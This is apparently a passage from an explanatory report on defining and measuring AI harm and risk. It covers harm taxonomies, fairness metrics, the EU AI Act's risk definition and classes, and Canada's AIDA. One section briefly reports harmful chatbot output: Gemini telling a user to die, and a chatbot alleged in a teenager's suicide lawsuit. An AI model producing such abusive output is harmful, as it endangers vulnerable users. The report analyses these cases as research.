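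An imperfect program can't make all of these figures equal when the groups reoffend at different rates. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an Indian database of AI safety risks, states the general result that equal outcomes across groups are mathematically impossible unless the data meet conditions they often can't meet. Somebody has to choose which inequality to tolerate, and the overall error rate doesn't help with that choice.

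Speech recognition is a simpler example of how an average can hide harm to one group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which the word error rate (roughly, mistakes per word spoken) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If one speaker in ten were Black, the overall rate would be about 0.21, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. These figures are for older systems. Some users also described changing the way they talked so that the software would recognize their speech, and resenting having to.

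### Harm that has happened and harm that might

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual distinction between harm and risk. A harm is an actual physical, psychological, social or economic loss, while a risk is a loss that might still happen. One of the paper's examples is a Dutch system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The families lost money and were treated unequally, which are harms that can be described without a probability.

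Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, argue that the choice of word has consequences. Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC, an open database of incidents involving AI and other algorithms. He and Kanayama think that talk of "risk" lets companies present real damage as speculation, so that they can discuss AI safety in public without committing themselves to change anything. (They also think that superintelligence crowds out biased hiring software in the press, a complaint that became central to the later dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.)

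They offer no evidence about companies' motives. Engineers and insurers used "risk" long before any AI company existed, so its popularity can be explained without bad motives. Companies don't always avoid the word "harm" either, since eight of the eleven people who wrote Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms listed Google as an affiliation. The effect on readers could still be real, whatever the intention.

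Pownall and Kanayama make a stronger case when they list publications that confuse the terms. A Microsoft taxonomy, for instance, classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong, so an engineer would call it a hazard. But their own usage is imprecise too. They define risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which would make every risk a certainty, and the annotators of AIAAIC's database mark each harm as either "actual" or "potential".

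Distinguishing past harm from the risk of future harm is useful because they call for different evidence and remedies. A regulator can count last year's wrongful rejections, find the applicants and order compensation. It can only forecast next year's and try to prevent them. People who study harm also make forecasts. Shelby and colleagues wanted developers to use their taxonomy before releasing a product, when the harms it lists are still only possible.

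### A taxonomy of five kinds

Shelby and colleagues define harms from algorithmic systems as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They call these harms "sociotechnical" because they come from a system's design together with the society that uses it. The team collected 172 papers and frameworks, most of them from computing research, noted every harm that each one described, and grouped the results:

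| Type of harm | What goes wrong | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reflects beliefs that place some social groups below others | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed |
| Allocative | The system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Loss of opportunity; economic loss |
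| Quality of service | The system works worse for some groups | Alienation; extra effort; loss of a service or its benefits |
| Interpersonal | The system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Societal | The system damages institutions, culture or the environment, often indirectly | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; large-scale socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

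Allocative harm concerns what people get, and representational harm concerns how a system portrays them. An advertiser that shows housing advertisements only to some racial groups causes allocative harm, because the others have fewer homes to choose from. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for names that suggested a Black person. These advertisements caused representational harm by demeaning people with those names, even when nobody lost a home or a job. They could also cause a material loss if an employer looked up an applicant and drew the wrong conclusion. An estimate of expected loss in dollars would include the lost job but not the representational harm.

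The taxonomy does not rank harms or give their frequency. Shelby and colleagues list, under interpersonal harm, an office worker whose photo software unexpectedly showed a picture of their dead mother. They also list a woman whose controlling former partner had begun to turn up wherever she went, and who then discovered that somebody else was connected to her car's app. The table gives no basis for deciding which company should act first, though most people would choose the car company.

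A list of harms also depends on what researchers had written about. Shelby and colleagues say that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views, and warn that any such list can distract people from harms that aren't on it. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, found no mention of caste in Western taxonomies. Many Indians write their names with initials to conceal their caste, which protects them but also makes bias against them harder to detect. The category "stereotyping" is broad enough to cover caste, but a developer in California who worked through the table might never think to check for it.

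### Physical damage, distress and discrimination

The older discipline of system safety, which spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s, considered far fewer kinds of harm. Its engineers counted harm to people and property, and later to the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains why they confined themselves to physical harm. The machines of that time followed fixed rules and had little connection to one another, so they could do few other kinds of damage. Injuries and wreckage are also fairly easy to measure, and nobody disputes that they are bad. When engineers studied mental strain, such as that of a pilot facing a crowded cockpit display, they did so mainly because a tired pilot might crash.

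Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, wants AI safety to consider discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy as well as physical accidents. He defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and argues that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help decide which risks are unacceptable, so that they can discuss whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. With system A, employers get cheap screening while applicants are harmed by its errors, so a decision by employers alone is unlikely to establish what applicants would accept.

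*Risk of What?*, which Habli co-wrote, adds psychological harm to the traditional list. This means emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to mental illness. The threshold is deliberately low, but a system that occasionally frustrates people can still be safe, because safety depends on whether the risk is acceptable. The precedent is social media, where evidence that platforms could contribute to depression and eating disorders led Britain to define harm as "physical or psychological" in its Online Safety Act of 2023.

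Fearnley and colleagues give several examples of AI doing the same. Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about households led by grandparents by telling the user to die. A lawsuit over a teenager's suicide makes a more serious allegation against another company's chatbot. A telephone assistant in Britain's health service could exhaust doctors by taking all the easy consultations and leaving them only difficult ones. To show that existing methods can handle such harm, they draw a "bow-tie" diagram. The unwanted event, here abusive output, goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst writes the controls between them, such as adversarial testing before release and limits on how often a user can interact with the system.

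Fearnley and colleagues exclude what they call systemic harms, which include discrimination, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms. Such harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so an engineer can't find them by testing a model's outputs. Including them would also stretch safety to cover almost everything people value, as the philosopher John Tasioulas complained after a government summit on AI safety in 2023. They assign these harms to "ethical AI", of which "safe AI" is one part. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, add that the meaning of "safety" has already spread to milder harms and new kinds of harm. Including psychological harm with a low threshold arguably extends the meaning in both ways.

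The objection about testing is convincing for the erosion of democracy but much weaker for discrimination in hiring, because a tester can submit the same résumé under different names and compare the results. Oddly, the boundary would also count an applicant's distress at being wrongly rejected by system A as harm, but not the loss of the job. The employer could then make the tool safer, by this definition, by wording its rejection letters more kindly.

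Aggarwal and colleagues instead treat a danger as a safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Bias from skewed training data qualifies, but labour-market disruption and digital addiction don't. By this test, system A's wrongful rejections are a safety problem whether or not anybody is upset. Applying the test requires guessing what a future version could do, but it makes engineers responsible for things they can change, which seems a better basis for a boundary than the kind of damage.

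### Equal averages, unequal risks

Aggarwal and colleagues also write that, for AI, analysts can usually judge how severe a harm would be but often can't estimate its probability. Research on fairness in hiring likewise seems to measure severity but rarely probability. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 21 fairness measures and concluded that 20 of them describe only the severity of unfairness. Of 28 evaluations that used the measures, 21 reported a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary.

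The count of 20 is a little harsh, because Wilson and colleagues accept something as a measure of uncertainty only if it is itself a valid probability, and several of the measures that fail this test are differences between probabilities. The missing estimates of variation are the more serious finding. "Severity" here means only the size of a gap between groups, so it doesn't measure how much worse a rejection is for somebody about to lose their home.

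The paper's main example is disparate impact, the lowest group selection rate divided by the highest. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.8. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional sign of discrimination. Wilson and colleagues compare two situations in which the ratio averages 0.85, which looks acceptable. In the situation where the ratio varies more, the probability that it falls below 0.8 is over 60% greater.

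A simpler invented case shows why. One hiring tool produces a ratio of 0.85 in every round of hiring, while another produces 1.0 in half the rounds and 0.7 in the other half. Both average 0.85, but only the second ever falls below the threshold, which it does half the time. If both averaged 0.75, the steady tool would do worse, because it would fail every time, while one that alternated between 0.9 and 0.6 would fail only half the time. Both the average and the spread are therefore needed, as Kaplan and Garrick said of expected loss.

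Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment that Wilson and Caliskan had published in 2024, in which three language models ranked résumés for real job advertisements in nine occupations. The researchers had added names that suggested Black or white men and women, so that equally qualified candidates differed only in apparent race and gender. The models significantly preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, the same kind of bias that the COMPAS report had described eight years earlier in an older kind of system.

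The new analysis compared how one of the models treated white and Black men when it chose the top 50 candidates. The ratio averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.04 to 1.0. It fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases, but below 0.67, which marks the smallest gap that would be statistically significant in such a sample, in only 21%. The difference between these percentages comes entirely from the choice of what counts as discrimination. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest describing the probability of harm as a range, from about 20% to 57%. They call the knowledge behind this range weak, partly because no human reviewed the rankings, as somebody might in a real company.

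Risk science adds a lot here, because an employer who learns only that the average ratio is 0.76 can't tell whether the bias is steady or erratic. But the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher, so it would also be 0.76 if Black men had the advantage. A reader still needs the figures of 85.1% and 8.6% to know which group was disadvantaged.

### Ranking the people who are harmed

Vei and colleagues use a measure that takes into account who is harmed. They require only a ranking of harms by severity, not a numerical score for each, because people may agree that a bodily injury is worse than a financial loss without agreeing how many times worse. They used 816 annotations that experts made for the AIAAIC database in March and April 2024, each recording a kind of harm and the groups it affected.

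For demonstration, they ranked nine groups by how serious it is when AI harms them. From least to most serious, the order is artists, "subjects" (a category in the database), businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. For each kind of harm, they then worked out what share of the annotations concerned each group. Their score, AIH, is the area under a curve that plots the ranks against the running total of those shares. With M groups, where fₖ is the share of the group ranked k, the area is:

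AIH = f₁(1 − ½)/M + f₂(2 − ½)/M + … + f_M(M − ½)/M

The shares add up to 1, so this equals the average rank minus one half, divided by M. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of 8.15, between government and the general public. Physical harms scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

AIH shows whether a kind of harm tends to fall on groups that somebody has placed high in the ranking. Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but an average rank can't measure that. The score would be 0.5 if every annotation concerned workers, who are fifth of the nine groups, if half concerned artists and half the general public, or if all nine groups had equal shares.

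So the scores depend heavily on how the groups are ranked. Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and invite users to supply their own. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the order of the harms hardly changed. But under the most and least favourable rankings possible, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Many AI ethics researchers presumably think that harm to vulnerable groups is worse than harm to the general public. Swapping those two groups to reflect that view would be enough to lower the score for political harms.

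The method also assigns severity by group rather than by injury, so a worker's bruise and a worker's death rank the same. It gives every annotation equal weight, whether the incident hurt one person or thousands of Dutch families. AIH is a reasonable way to make a committee state whose harm it considers worst, but it is a much less reliable guide to where AI does the most damage.

### Who the 10,000 are

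System A's wrongful rejections are harms in the plainest sense. Its 10,000 rejected applicants have each lost $1,000, and an auditor could find them. Whether the harm is also allocative, as Shelby and colleagues use the term, depends on who they are. Suppose that 9 million of the 10 million applications come from a majority group and 1 million from a minority:

| | Majority rejected in error | Minority rejected in error | Total loss |
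|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall evenly | 9,000 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| Errors fall mostly on the minority | 4,500 | 5,500 | $10 million |

Both rows have an average error rate of 1 in 1,000 and an expected loss of $10 million. In the lower row, however, a minority applicant is 11 times as likely as a majority applicant to lose a job because of the tool's mistake. The 80% rule wouldn't detect this, because the groups' pass rates are still close. If an error-free tool would pass 100 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the real one passes 99.5 majority applicants and 94.5 minority applicants, a ratio of 0.95.

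The 10,000 rejections may be spread over fewer than 10,000 people. If a flaw in the software rejected the same 500 applicants 20 times each, the total loss would still be $10 million, but each applicant would lose $20,000 and perhaps conclude that nobody would ever hire them.

System B has so far harmed nobody, so a definition that counted only realised harm would rank it as less harmful than a tool that had wrongly rejected a single applicant. On the day of the attack, it would suddenly become 10,000 times as harmful as a year of system A. Counting possible harm as well avoids that absurd jump, but it again relies on the 1 in 10,000 probability, which nobody knows how to check. It also leaves open whose property the attack would destroy, which matters because a $100 billion loss to insured companies is a different harm from the same loss to uninsured households.

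## Risk in the EU AI Act and in official standards (from 2021)

The Society for Risk Analysis once suggested that authors could choose any definition of risk and explain it, but a legislature has to choose one for everybody because its laws impose duties on companies. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. The Act defines risk in nearly the same words as the safety standards for manufacturers, and applies the definition to discrimination and unfair trials as well as to injuries.

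### How the definition entered the Act

Mahler explained in *Between risk management and proportionality* (2022) that the 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their level of risk. However, the proposal's list of definitions apparently did not include "risk". *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts seven versions of the text between 2021 and 2024. In an early revision from November 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added definitions of "critical infrastructure", "personal data" and "non-personal data", but not of "risk".

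"Risk" seems to have entered the list of definitions with the European Parliament's version of June 2023, which the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert reproduces. Parliament numbered its definition 1a, and EU legislators use such letters for entries that they insert between existing ones. It also added definition 1b, which described a "significant risk" as one that is significant because of its combined severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. This definition was partly circular and didn't specify the level at which a risk becomes significant. But under it, assessors would have had to consider how long a harm lasts and who suffers it, which a formula based only on probability and severity leaves out.

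In the final text, published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity, in Parliament's exact wording. Article 3 no longer defines "significant risk", although Article 6(3) still exempts some systems from the strictest duties if they pose no significant risk of harm. Article 3 doesn't define "harm" either. Elsewhere the Act refers repeatedly to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, which are the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that it also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

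The Act's reference to rights matters for system A, the hiring tool, because its wrongful rejections arguably fall outside the manufacturers' guide. Under the Act, rejections that fell mostly on a minority would plainly count as harm, since non-discrimination is a Charter right. If the errors fell evenly on everyone, a lawyer would have to find another right they infringed.

### Classes that depend on lists

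The Act sorts AI systems into classes, and a system's class determines the duties of its provider, who develops it or puts it on the market, and its deployer, who uses it. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes four classes:

| Class | What the Act does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the practice, with some exceptions | Social scoring; inferring employees' emotions; indiscriminately collecting facial images for a recognition database |
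| High risk | Imposes detailed requirements before and after sale | Sifting CVs; grading exams; scoring credit; running power grids; safety components of medical devices |
| Limited risk | Requires disclosure | Chatbots; deepfakes |
| Minimal risk | Encourages voluntary codes of conduct | Spam filters; video games |

Gasiola and colleagues leave out limited risk because legal scholars have argued that it is not a separate level. For instance, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to tell them they are talking to a machine.

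Legislators judged the risks of whole categories in advance and listed the results, so a company finds its system's risk class mostly by looking up what the system is for. Sifting job applications is a listed use, so a system that does it is presumed to be high-risk whether it wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand or one in a million.

System B, the general-purpose model, doesn't fit the table because it has no single purpose to look up. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and their "systemic risk". If a company built System B into a product for grading exams, the product would be high-risk because it grades exams, regardless of the possible cyberattack.

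Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether the Act is truly risk-based. His objections include its closed, predefined categories and its limited use of empirical evidence. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, contrasts the Act with EU meat inspection. Inspectors measure the risk to public health by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and they send any animal or carcass that shows signs of danger for further examination. A meat law modelled on the AI Act would instead name the most dangerous kinds of meat in advance and require inspectors to examine all of them.

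Fry also points out that regulators don't agree on what "risk-based" means. The approach became popular in Britain in the 1990s as a remedy for over-regulation, because it let officials concentrate on the worst dangers and leave other businesses alone. The Act's lists serve that purpose even though nobody derived them by calculation. A list is also easy to apply, and a seller can't easily dispute that its system is covered. But a harmless system with a listed use starts out in the high-risk class, and a dangerous one with an unlisted use stays out of that class until somebody changes the list.

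The Act does call for estimates of risk at several later points. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Article 6(3) lets a company remove its own system from the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm in practice. System A's seller would have trouble making that case, because the tool helps decide who gets a job. Some bans also require an estimate. For example, the Act bans a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

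Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously. They must identify the dangers of normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimate how likely and how severe these are, and take measures until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Teichmann compares this with a rule from industrial safety, under which a company keeps reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. But the Act gives no figure for how much bias or loss of privacy is acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in anything from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. Under a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the high-risk duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,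 July 2026).

### The probability of what?

Without an official method, companies have to interpret "probability", "severity" and "combination" themselves. Gasiola and colleagues go through the possible readings. They start with probability, which depends on the event the analyst has in mind. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days with similar conditions. It could also mean that rain will fall for 40% of the day, or over 40% of the region, and in both of those cases it is almost certain to rain somewhere that day.

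System A has the same ambiguity. The chance that it wrongly rejects any one application is 0.1%. With about 27,000 applications a day, it is more likely than not to make a mistake within the first 40 minutes, and over 10 million applications a mistake is practically certain:

1 − 0.999^10,000,000 ≈ 1

Someone who sends 100 applications through the tool has a roughly 10% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. All these figures are correct, but a seller who wanted the tool to look safe would quote the 0.1%, and a campaigner would quote the practical certainty. The expected loss also ranges from $1 per application to $10 million per year, so "low probability" and "low risk" mean little until somebody specifies the event and the period.

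Gasiola and colleagues are concerned about small harms that accumulate. One social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, and harmful posts may be rare. But a person who reads thousands of posts could still suffer serious harm, which an assessor would miss by considering each post separately.

Some probabilities are hard to measure even when everyone agrees on the event. Tracing the later effects of a CV-scoring tool could require more data than small companies can afford to collect. Other events, such as the use of a particular model to make a biological weapon, have never happened. An analyst who equates probability with observed frequency may put the probability of such an event at zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives, gets a figure above zero. A cautious regulator could instead use the highest probability reasonably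 compatible with the evidence.

Suppose that system B has run for ten years without an attack, and that the analysts know nothing else about it:

| Method | Annual probability | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | $0 |
| Bayesian estimate, treating every probability as equally likely at the start | 1 in 12 | $8.3 billion |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 26% | $26 billion |

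None of these is close to the assumed 1 in 10,000, because ten years is too short a record for such a rare event. In practice an analyst would also know something about the model and its safeguards, and most of the estimate would come from that knowledge. Gasiola and colleagues recommend calculating the probability under several interpretations, which makes the disagreement visible. But a regulator who receives estimates of both zero and 26% still has to decide what to do.

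### Severity without a common unit

Infringements of rights are harder to measure than deaths or repair costs. If a company secretly monitors someone's messages, that person may lose control over their life, fear what will happen to the data, or become reluctant to speak freely, and none of these harms leaves visible damage. People also value the same thing differently. A house, for example, can be worth more to its owner than its market price. A widely used system may also affect so many people that nobody can trace all the consequences.

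Money can measure harm to some rights. Property has a price, and courts award damages for violations of other rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, for example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. But €400 compensates one person for one infringement, and it would be strange to conclude that 2,500 such transfers are as bad as destroying a €1 million building. Freedom of expression and the rule of law have no obvious price. The Commission stated in its impact assessment that it could not quantify the Act's impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

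Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest an ordinal scale, which is a ranking like the one Vei and colleagues used. When a court decides that protecting personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks one interest above the other, and a researcher can piece together a scale from many such rulings. The ranking may not be stable, though, because the same court could decide the opposite if the intrusion were trivial and the cost to the business ruinous.

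An ordinal scale is enough to identify the worst harms, or to compare two harms that are equally likely. It isn't enough to calculate expected loss. Suppose a committee ranks harms as low, medium, high or very high, and has to compare a 10% chance of a high harm with a 20% chance of a medium one:

| Numbers for low, medium, high and very high | 10% chance of high | 20% chance of medium |
|---|---|---|
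| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 10 | 2 |

Both sets of numbers are consistent with the committee's ranking, but the greater risk under one set is the lesser risk under the other. Gasiola and colleagues mention proposals for coarse scales that increase geometrically, like the numbers in the lower row. Values on these scales can be multiplied, but the ranking alone doesn't show that each step is ten times worse than the one below it, so somebody has to justify that claim.

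### Four readings of "combination"

The most familiar reading of "risk" is expected loss, which Gasiola and colleagues call "expected risk". A regulator could class every system whose expected loss is above a certain level as high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues object, as Kaplan and Garrick had earlier, that a very severe harm can get a low score because it is unlikely.

Under their second reading, **balancing**, an official also considers what the system is good for and how burdensome regulation would be. The official first weighs the system's possible harm to people's rights against its legitimate purpose, which gives the risk the system poses without regulation. The official then compares how far each form of regulation would lower that risk with the burden it would place on providers, deployers and regulators, and chooses the lightest class that brings the risk down to an acceptable level.

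The rules on emotion recognition fit this account well. The Act bans software that infers employees' emotions, except for medical and safety purposes. The intrusion may be just as great in the excepted cases, so the purpose must explain the different treatment. Ebers lists the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's faults. That criticism is compatible with this account, because legislators can weigh benefits when they write an exception without requiring anyone to weigh them for an individual system.

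Under a **severity-first** approach, a regulator first assesses how severe the harm would be, then estimates its probability only for systems above some severity threshold. A **probability-first** approach does the reverse. The order matters because a system that falls below the first threshold gets no further assessment.

With invented thresholds, the four readings sort systems A and B like this:

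| Reading | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss above $5 million a year | High-risk | High-risk |
| Balancing | Depends on benefits and costs | Depends on benefits and costs |
| Severity-first: at least $1 million per event, then expected loss | Not high-risk ($1,000 per rejection) | High-risk |
| Probability-first: at least 1% a year, then expected loss | High-risk (practically certain) | Not high-risk (0.01%) |

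Expected loss cannot distinguish the two systems, because both lose $10 million in an average year. Balancing distinguishes them only if they differ in some other way. If regulation halved either system's loss, it would save $5 million a year, which would be worthwhile if the checks cost $1 million but not if they cost $20 million. Balancing could also excuse system A's errors if the benefit were large, even though employers would get most of the benefit and applicants would bear the loss.

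The severity-first and probability-first approaches separate the systems in opposite directions, and the result again depends on how the analyst defines the event. If a whole year of wrongful rejections counts as one event, system A's severity rises to $10 million and it passes the severity test. If the event is a single application, system A fails the probability test because the probability is only 0.1%.

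Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. They point out that the high-risk list contains uses with severe effects on rights, and that a provider can argue afterwards that harm is unlikely in its case. They also cite the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in public places, which has some exceptions but otherwise applies without any calculation of probability.

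The structure of the high-risk rules is good evidence for this reading, but the facial recognition example is weaker evidence. A camera that scans every face in a square interferes with the privacy of everyone who passes through, so the probability of that harm is close to 100%. A regulator who multiplied probability by severity might also ban it. A better example would be a practice that the Act bans even though it rarely harms anyone.

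The treatment of systems A and B also shows that "severity" in the Act can't mean dollars lost per event. If it did, a severity-first list would include system B and leave out system A. The high-risk list does the reverse, because it covers hiring but not models with no particular purpose. Under the severity-first interpretation, legislators must have considered an unfair hiring decision severe because of its effect on a person's rights, however small the financial loss.

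### Risk hacking

A higher risk class brings more duties, so companies have an incentive to get their systems into a lower one. Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" for choosing methods of measurement to get a lower class. The provider or deployer often assesses the risk, and may also decide whether a system with a listed use can leave the high-risk class.

System A's seller could do this without falsifying anything, by quoting the error rate per application and measuring severity in dollars. It could also collect little data. If it rechecked only 100 decisions, it would have a 90% chance of finding no wrongful rejections. An analyst who equates probability with observed frequency would then put the risk at zero, and more data could only raise that estimate.

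A regulator could reverse that incentive by requiring the upper limit at 95% confidence. Checking 100 decisions and finding no errors would then give an estimate of about 3%, 30 times the true rate, and the seller would have to check many more decisions to lower it. Gasiola and colleagues discuss upper limits as one option among many and don't recommend a single estimate for every case. But the upper limit seems the safer default when the company doing the assessment profits from a low result.

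They give no examples of companies that have already done this, and the high-risk duties don't apply yet, so risk hacking is a plausible prediction based on companies' incentives. In Wilson and colleagues' reanalysis of résumé rankings, the probability of discrimination depended heavily on the threshold, and a company could defend whichever threshold suited it. The closed lists that Ebers criticises provide some protection here, because a tool that sifts CVs is on the list whichever statistics the company chooses.

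### Can a right have a probability?

Some legal scholars question whether anyone can quantify harm to a fundamental right. Gasiola and colleagues cite different versions of this objection by Gellert, by Yeung and Bygrave, and by Malgieri and Santos. Yeung and Bygrave understand such rights as moral boundaries on what governments and companies may do. On this view, a defendant who gets an unfair trial has suffered a wrong, even if the court's software treats 999 other defendants fairly. Multiplying that wrong by its probability of 1 in 1,000 treats it as something a large enough benefit could outweigh.

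Fry also objects that some AI technologies create uncertainties so deep that nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of a bad outcome, and that "risk" is the wrong word for them, which is consistent with Knight's use of the term. He argues too that choosing which risks to measure involves a judgement about whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups usually have little influence over that choice.

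Gasiola and colleagues reply that European courts already measure interferences with rights. To decide whether a limit on privacy is proportionate, a court has to assess how serious the intrusion is, and it may allow a minor one for a good purpose. They add that unless the EU regulates every AI system equally, somebody has to decide which ones pose more danger to rights, and that a method everyone can inspect is better than leaving the choice to companies.

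They also accept part of the objection about boundaries. They hold that the harm of violating the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, however useful the system is. But they allow such a system to move from the banned class to the high-risk class if the violation is very unlikely. Someone who sees rights as strict boundaries would reject that step. It is hard to avoid, though, because almost any software has a tiny chance of contributing to a grave injustice, and a law that ignored probability would have to ban nearly all software.

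The reply shows that regulators need to compare harms to rights with one another, but not that they can calculate those harms. A judge who finds one intrusion more serious than another has ranked them, and a ranking can't be multiplied by a probability. The severity-first reading can use a ranking in its first step, so it is the reading most compatible with what courts do.

EU law partly addresses Fry's point about incalculable dangers. European regulators have long followed the precautionary principle, which permits preventive measures against possible serious harm while the science is still uncertain. Teichmann interprets the Act's bans as precautionary. A ban doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability, so it can cover dangers that Knight would have called uncertainties. But the principle doesn't settle whose dangers deserve a ban, and ranking harms to rights doesn't settle it either,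 because somebody has to do the ranking.

### Standards written for organisations

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical details to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a company that follows these standards complies with the corresponding parts of the law. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the deadline has passed and the full set has not appeared. They consider several existing ISO standards strong candidates.

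This could cause a problem, because ISO defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to the people an AI system affects. System A's seller could follow ISO's guidance carefully and still leave the wrongful rejections out of its risk register, if the applicants were unlikely to find out why the tool had rejected them and so unlikely to sue.

Golpayegani and colleagues try to connect the two approaches in a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI risks. They distinguish a "consequence", the direct outcome of a risk for somebody's objectives, from an "impact", the resulting effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. For system A, the consequence might be that an employer's shortlist leaves out a qualified candidate, and the impact that the candidate stays unemployed. With separate fields for the two, readers would be able to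 see when a company had filled in only the consequence.

They tested the vocabulary on real systems, including VioGén, which the Spanish interior ministry uses to assess the risk of domestic violence. As with the COMPAS scores in American courts, "risk" here means the danger that the software is supposed to predict. The software also poses a risk itself, because if it underestimates the danger, the police may offer too little protection. The vocabulary can be used to record both kinds of risk, but using it doesn't ensure that a company will look for impacts it would prefer not to find.

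In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This is close to the definition in Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, but NIST, like ISO, includes positive consequences as well as negative ones. The framework also lists harms to people and ecosystems alongside harms to an organisation, so it covers more than an organisation's own objectives.

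The greater difference is who decides what risk is acceptable. NIST's framework is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system also makes the initial judgement, but a regulator can later reject it. If system A's seller decided that 10,000 wrongful rejections a year were tolerable, it could keep selling the system and still follow NIST's framework, but in the EU the same decision could put it in breach of the law.

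### Canada's bill about harm

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, describe the EU's law as risk-based and AIDA as harms-based, because AIDA would have classified systems by the harm they could do. They prefer an emphasis on risk because it draws regulators' attention to damage that has not happened yet and that existing cases may not reveal.

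The government did not draw the same contrast. *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022) calls the approach risk-based and says that the government designed it to align with the EU's. Under the bill, companies would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm before releasing a "high-impact" system. Officials would have decided which systems qualified by considering evidence of risk, the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and what harm had already occurred. The last two factors partly support the view that AIDA had a different emphasis, but the bill was still largely about preventing future harm.

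It differed more clearly from the EU Act in defining harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" was a separate category for unjustified adverse treatment on grounds such as race or sex. For example, a lender's system could use income, even though income is correlated with race, as long as it did not treat income as a stand-in for race or exaggerate the connection.

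The emphasis on individuals drew criticism in Parliament. In testimony on openparliament.ca, one witness called the definition so "siloed and individualized" that it would make the law ineffective against damage to whole communities. In testimony on the same site, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone wanted the definition to cover harms to democracy and cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The companion document says that an individual harm becomes more severe when it spreads across a group, but this doesn't cover a damaged election that leaves no identifiable person worse off.

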